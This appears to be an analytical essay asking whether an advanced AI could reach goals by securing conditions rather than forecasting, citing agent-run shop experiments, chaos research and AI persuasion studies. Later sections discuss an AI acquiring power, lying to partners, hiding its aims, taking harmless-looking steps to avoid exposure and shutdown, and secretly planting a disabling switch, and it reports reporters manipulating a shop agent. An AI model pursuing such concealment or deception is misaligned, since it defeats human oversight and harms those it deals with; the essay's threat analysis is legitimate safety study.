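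A test outside Anthropic in the same month went badly. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits At All Costs* reports that Claude agents ran a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* with $1,000 and ended in financial ruin after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters had manipulated the agent into giving away its stock. Most shops have friendlier customers, but anyone who lets an agent spend money can expect a few to try the same thing.

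People had less to do in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an experiment in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of the company's employees. The agents listed goods, made offers and agreed prices without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and after one of them the employees exchanged the actual goods. This is good evidence that agents can negotiate real deals without a person approving each one. However, Anthropic supplied the traders and the marketplace, and the goods already existed.

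### The missing test: a new market

No agent in these experiments was asked to create a market. Andon Labs and Anthropic chose the setting in advance (a vending machine, a café, a shop or a staff market), and people already knew how to buy from each. The agents therefore started after the stage where Sarasvathy expects effectual reasoning to matter most.

In the experiments, the agents also had an assigned goal, usually profit. An agent could choose candles instead of books, but if a partner offered a kitchen, it could not close the gift shop and run cookery classes instead. The agents also had little to offer a partner in return for a commitment, since they did not own the business and could not sign its lease. These limits, which people had set, may partly explain the agents' failures. When the agents did succeed, they relied on people who had already provided the money and premises and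 taken on legal responsibility.

Tungsten cubes were new to the office, but suppliers already made them and knew what they cost. A harder test would be for the AI to get a stranger to pay in advance for a product that nobody makes yet, let that stranger change the design, and then find a second customer who wants the resulting product.

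## Would an advanced AI succeed by creating the conditions it needs?

An advanced AI, a hypothetical system that exceeds the best humans at most tasks and pursues goals over long periods, could probably reach some goals even if it couldn't predict how it would get there. Engineers and founders already do this with ordinary abilities. But the AI would need continual access to whatever it was trying to control, enough money and help, and no opponents able to stop it. Greater intelligence might help it meet these conditions but would not guarantee them.

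### The argument in four premises

Some sceptics argue that the world is too unpredictable for any intelligence to outplan humanity. One reply is that an AI could control what it cannot predict:

1. Some outcomes are impossible to forecast far enough ahead, even for a very intelligent forecaster.
2. An agent can still bring about an outcome by securing the conditions on which it depends.
3. An advanced AI would have the means to secure those conditions, or could acquire them.
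4. Other people and other AIs would not undo its work.

If all four premises are true, limits on prediction do not by themselves cap what the AI can achieve.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. The post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* comes closest to making it. The post accepts that some systems are unpredictable but argues that an AI could control them or find a way around them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version of the third premise, that people will build or select AI systems to be highly competent and that such systems will therefore gain the power to achieve their goals. The fourth premise is an addition, which the argument needs because an AI could secure everything its goal requires and then lose it to somebody who wants something else.

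### How far ahead can any intelligence see?

The best evidence for the first premise comes from chaotic systems. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits even a forecaster with unlimited computing power, because no measurement is perfectly precise. For example, weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

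Pinball shows how quickly this happens. Each time the ball hits a round bumper, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. If a forecaster knew the position to within the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, the uncertainty after 12 bounces would be 5¹² times as large, or about 2.4 centimetres. That is nearly the width of the ball, so AI Impacts puts the limit of prediction at 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely, if that were possible, would extend the limit by only about four bounces.

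Showing that human affairs are chaotic in this sense is harder. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that where neurons behave chaotically, small uncertainties typically multiply by about 2.7 in less than a second. Even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would then soon stop matching the original. But people are still predictable in many ways. For example, most employees will turn up for work tomorrow. *Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) accepts that human behaviour is not wholly unpredictable, and leaves open how much of it is chaotic.

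Heninger and Johnson also point out that a forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system without predicting particular events. This helps an AI that needs a thousand customers more than it helps an AI that needs a particular minister to change his mind.

The first premise is therefore true of some outcomes, though nobody knows how many. The number matters less than it may seem, because an advanced AI that could forecast nearly everything would have less need to replace prediction with control, and the sceptics' objection would no longer apply.

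### Predicting and steering

People have long hoped to control what they cannot forecast. In about 1950, the mathematician John von Neumann told an audience that computers would make this possible for the weather. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* gives the physicist Freeman Dyson's recollection of von Neumann's message: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control."

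Scientists have made some progress in controlling simplified systems. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) describes how two Japanese scientists used tiny nudges to keep a toy model of a flow in whichever of two patterns they chose. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, which swings chaotically when left alone but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. The real atmosphere is much harder to control. People can seed clouds, but they still cannot steer a hurricane seventy-five years after von Neumann's talk.

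Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book, explains that good predictors with the same information tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict. But agents that are equally good at steering may aim for completely different outcomes, like two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war. The book argues that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

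Their example of steering is Stockfish, a chess program that beats every human player. It looks for moves that leave its opponent in trouble whatever she does, so it does not need to forecast which moves she will choose. This supports the second premise, but Stockfish can do it only because it has complete conditional predictions, meaning that it knows exactly how each possible move would change the board. A company entering a new market has no complete list of the moves its rivals could make.

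Steering, in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, is therefore not an alternative to prediction. They cite a theorem by von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern that, roughly, any agent pursuing its preferences efficiently acts as if it assigned a probability and a value to each possible outcome. They also argue that good prediction requires steering, since a scientist has to plan and run experiments to find things out. Their account supports the claim that a capable AI would be good at both, but not that it could steer well while predicting badly.

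#### Control has to continue

Control also usually requires the agent to keep intervening. AI Impacts notes that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their actions every day as new uncertainties grew. A person balancing a broom must also keep adjusting, because the broom falls soon after she looks away.

This makes one kind of story about AI implausible. In the story, an AI confined to a computer says something to its guard, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone, and a long chain of events ends with factories building weapons for the AI. AI Impacts calls such a plan ridiculous because no intelligence could predict every step. An AI that could watch and correct each step would not need to predict them all, but it would need access to the people and machines involved, which a confined AI does not have.

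Thinking faster helps an AI only when the system it controls also responds quickly. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can steady a machine that no person could, but it can't find out any sooner whether customers will renew a one-year contract.

### Would it have the means?

Money, computing power and contacts are useful for almost any goal, so an AI would have a reason to acquire them whatever its final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. These resources also reduce the need for foresight.

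Suppose an AI will need a rare component in three years. Ten companies make it now, but only one will still make it then, and nobody can tell which. If the AI can afford a contract with only one company, it has a 10% chance of getting the component. A forecast that narrowed the list to five companies would double that chance, but so would enough money for a second contract. If the AI could afford contracts with all ten, it would not need a forecast.

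More money can therefore substitute for better foresight here, and it may be easier to obtain. Predicting each extra bounce of the pinball requires a measurement five times as precise, while each extra contract costs about as much as the last. But nine of the ten contracts will be wasted, and buying all of them works only because the AI can list the companies. If nobody has thought of the threat, the AI can't buy protection against it in advance. It would do better to keep some money to spend after the surprise.

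None of this shows that an AI would obtain the resources. Most founders could use more money but don't get it. The step from competence to power in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* needs separate evidence, because others own nearly everything the AI would want.

#### Does intelligence bring power?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence brings power as reliably as the third premise requires. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and men who became doctors about 1.2. If scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of Swedish men score higher than the average head of a large company. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, companies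 would choose leaders from the top 0.1%.

AI Impacts replies that companies may have to trade intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma. A company that could get both might still prefer the more intelligent candidate. The Swedish scores also cover a narrow range compared with the difference between a person and an advanced AI, so they can't show what happens far outside that range. They are better evidence that intelligence alone is not enough to put somebody in charge.

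Barak and Edelman are also sceptical that extra intelligence would help an AI manipulate people. They compare manipulating people to trying to talk a dog into giving up a bone, or a child into giving up a toy. Heninger and Johnson add that people would be harder to manipulate if some of their behaviour is inherently unpredictable, because a manipulator could not work out in advance how they would respond. Both objections were reasonable guesses at the time, but researchers have since tested how well AI persuades people.

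### How persuasive is AI already?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

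The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the proposals and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than they did. The AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and none of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI.

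In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it could provide, and apparently not from forecasting how each person would respond. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Earlier research also suggests that forecasting individual responses matters little, though less clearly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that one set of large experiments found only small effects from tailoring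 messages to the individual, while another study found significant ones.

This weakens the argument that unpredictable people are hard to influence. A persuader who gives everybody the same facts can change the average opinion without knowing who will change their mind. But shifting an average gives much less power than controlling a person, and the effect faded. Among participants in the first three experiments who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new decision about donating.

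The setting also favoured persuasion. Participants were paid, had volunteered for the study and typically talked for about 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI might not be able to reach the people it wanted to persuade, because platforms check who their users are and people have limited attention. A finance director asked to approve a large order also has colleagues who can object, and stands to lose more than a £1 bonus.

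For the third premise, the experiments show that AI can already win people over in conversation, which is one of the means a founder needs. They do not show that AI can turn this ability into lasting power. To do that, it would have to persuade people to sign something before the effect of the conversation wore off.

### Would others undo its work?

Barak and Edelman argue that an advanced AI would compete with people who have AI systems of their own. By the time such an AI exists, these systems will do short tasks extremely well, such as finding security flaws or checking a design. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect the AI-run company to have little advantage, because extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches.

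AI Impacts thinks this goes too far. Intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic system, such as in finding good rules of thumb, and people are bad at many things that are predictable in principle. Barak and Edelman's reasoning suggests that the gap would be smaller than one might expect, but not that it would be close to zero.

The AI company would not have to plan ten years ahead if it could act, see what happened and correct itself faster than its competitor. The human chief executive could also work this way with her AI advisers, so control without long forecasts would help both companies. But the AI company would decide faster because it would not have to wait for a human's approval, which makes the comparison less favourable to the human chief executive in this respect.

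Likewise, an AI that out-argues human debaters loses that advantage against an opponent who uses an equally good AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the companies supplying the AI could then gain influence, because they decide which positions it will argue for.

Opponents may also have an easier task than the AI, because stopping a project often takes less effort than completing it. To open a factory, the AI's company might need a site, a loan, a power connection and a permit, and an opponent may need to block only one of them. This advantage shrinks considerably once the factory is running and a town depends on it for jobs, so whether others could undo the AI's work depends partly on how early they noticed it.

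#### Delays that intelligence does not remove

Even without opponents, some things take time. Suppose it takes 12 months to design a product and negotiate with suppliers, and another 12 months to run safety tests and build a factory. An AI that did the first part a hundred times faster would finish it in under four days, but the whole project would still take slightly more than a year, which is only about twice as fast.

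The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument about speed in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response by oliviahelens, they expect AI to transform the economy and society slowly, and they distinguish progress in AI methods from the work of turning those methods into useful applications. For example, a hospital may take years to change how it works after a better program for reading scans becomes available.

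oliviahelens objects that superintelligent AI may be so different from earlier technologies that their history is a poor guide. This is a fair objection to using past adoption rates as a forecast. An AI with its own goals would not have to wait for every hospital to adopt it either. But as long as it needed people to grant permits, lend money or build things, it would face many of the same delays, and each delay would give others more time to respond.

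### Where the comparison with founders breaks down

The founders in Sarasvathy's theory can do without market forecasts partly because they get voluntary help from other people, can change their goals and can survive failure. An advanced AI might lack some or all of these advantages.

#### Willing partners

An AI could offer partners good terms, as any company can, and it might be better than a human founder at finding deals that benefit both sides. But people who commit something to a venture also have to consider what happens later. An AI that grew more powerful than its partners, for example, might no longer need them. A supplier who foresaw this would ask for payment in advance or refuse to join.

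The AI could try to get around this by lying about what it wanted. That might win commitments quickly, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But a partner who discovered the lie would have a reason to withdraw and warn others. The AI would then have to predict who might find out, and so do some of the forecasting that voluntary commitments make unnecessary.

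#### Goals that partners can change

A founder is usually content to switch to blue widgets if a customer pays for them. An AI with a fixed goal might not be able to accept such changes. Its approach would then be closer to Sarasvathy's visionary strategy, which relies heavily on prediction.

An AI could still be flexible about how it reaches its goal. If it wanted money for some later purpose, it could earn it from catering or software. Its freedom therefore depends mainly on how many outcomes would satisfy it. Yudkowsky and Soares's account leaves this open, since an agent can steer towards anything. The goal "earn a profit for the owner" leaves nearly as much freedom as an ordinary founder has, while "make this design the world standard" leaves very little.

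#### Failures it could afford

Founders limit their losses so that they can try again. An AI whose aims people would oppose might not get another chance, because a failed attempt could reveal those aims and lead people to shut it down.

Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failure exposes the AI and ends its efforts. If it can otherwise keep trying for as long as it likes, and the attempts are independent, it eventually succeeds with probability

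*p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

This is the share of successes among all the ways its efforts can end. The table shows the result when each attempt has a 10% chance of success.

| Chance that a failure ends its efforts | Chance that it eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

A patient founder with small losses is near the top of the table, although she will eventually run out of time. An AI with aims that people would reject may be near the bottom. It could move up by taking small steps that look harmless when they fail, such as starting a business that closes for ordinary reasons. People can move it back down by monitoring it and acting on what they find.

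If the AI could not try again after a failure, it would also have to decide when to make its only attempt. To do this well, it would have to forecast its chance of success now and how that chance would change if it waited. These forecasts are difficult, and the AI could not check them by trying, so it could not learn from small mistakes as founders do.

An AI whose aims people accept would not have this problem. It could fail openly, explain what went wrong and ask for more money. The comparison with founders is therefore a better fit for an AI that works with people than for one that works against them.

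### One plug for ten bicycle makers

Suppose an advanced AI works for a company that makes chargers for electric delivery bicycles. The market has ten bicycle makers, each using a different charging plug, and the AI's goal is to get most of them to adopt the company's plug within five years. The AI could try to forecast what the makers will want, or it could seek commitments from them.

#### Forecasting the standard

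If the AI forecasts, it studies the makers' sales, patents and plans, predicts what they will need in five years and designs a plug to match. The company then builds a factory to have the plug ready in time.

Suppose the plan works only if five forecasts are correct, such as what voltage the batteries will use, what safety rules will require and whether the largest maker will promote its own plug. If each forecast has an 80% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 90% chance, that rises to 59%. Better forecasting helps a lot, but some of these facts may not exist yet. If the largest maker's managers have not discussed plugs, they have not made a decision that analysis could uncover.

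#### Building commitments

Now suppose every maker would gain from a common plug, but only if at least four others used it too, so no maker wants to go first. An accurate forecaster would predict that none will adopt it, and the forecast would be correct if the AI did nothing.

Instead, the AI offers each maker an assurance contract, which takes effect only if at least five makers sign. A maker can sign without the risk of being the only one with the new plug. If five sign, the standard has its first users, and the other makers have a reason to follow. The AI has changed the outcome without forecasting the market, by removing the risk that held the makers back.

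The AI still has to expect that the plug will work, that courts will enforce the contract and that competition law allows such an agreement. It also has to understand why the makers are waiting. If they are waiting because of the cost of changing their production lines, the contract will not help. But the AI can learn this by asking, and it loses little if they refuse.

The makers may also want to change the plug. Suppose the AI's goal includes keeping a latch that its company has patented, and each maker that joins has a 10% chance of insisting on removing it. The latch then has about a 59% chance of surviving five makers and about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. An effectual founder could drop the latch and sell whatever plug the makers wanted. The AI would have to refuse and risk losing the maker, or offer something else in return.

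The AI's skill at persuasion would help here, but perhaps not as much as the experiments suggest. Even if it convinced an engineer in a 14-minute chat, her company's lawyers and finance department might then take six months to approve the contract, and she might be less enthusiastic by then.

| | Forecasting | Building commitments |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI needs to know | What makers, rivals and regulators will do over five years | What each maker would accept now, and whether it will keep its promise |
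| What it needs to have | Good data and enough money to build early | Access to the makers, something to offer and enforceable contracts |
| How it can fail | One important forecast is wrong | Too few makers sign, or they demand a different plug |
| When it finds out | Possibly after building the factory | Often before building anything |

The AI would probably combine forecasting with building commitments. It could use forecasts to decide which makers to approach first, then correct the forecasts using their answers. Building commitments looks better when the AI can reach the makers and the company is flexible about the plug, but forecasting looks better if the factory takes so long to build that the company cannot wait for signatures.

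Neither approach protects the AI from others acting on the same market. A rival charger company could offer a similar contract and sign six makers, leaving too few for the AI's contract to take effect. A regulator could require a different plug. Safety tests could also take two of the five years, however quickly the AI finished negotiating.

If only three makers signed, the contract would lapse, and the company would lose some legal fees and a few months. It could then try a different offer, because nobody objects to a charger company wanting to sell chargers. But if an AI secretly wanted the plug so that it could disable the bicycles later, and a maker's engineer found the hidden switch while testing the plug, the makers would be unlikely to consider a second offer.
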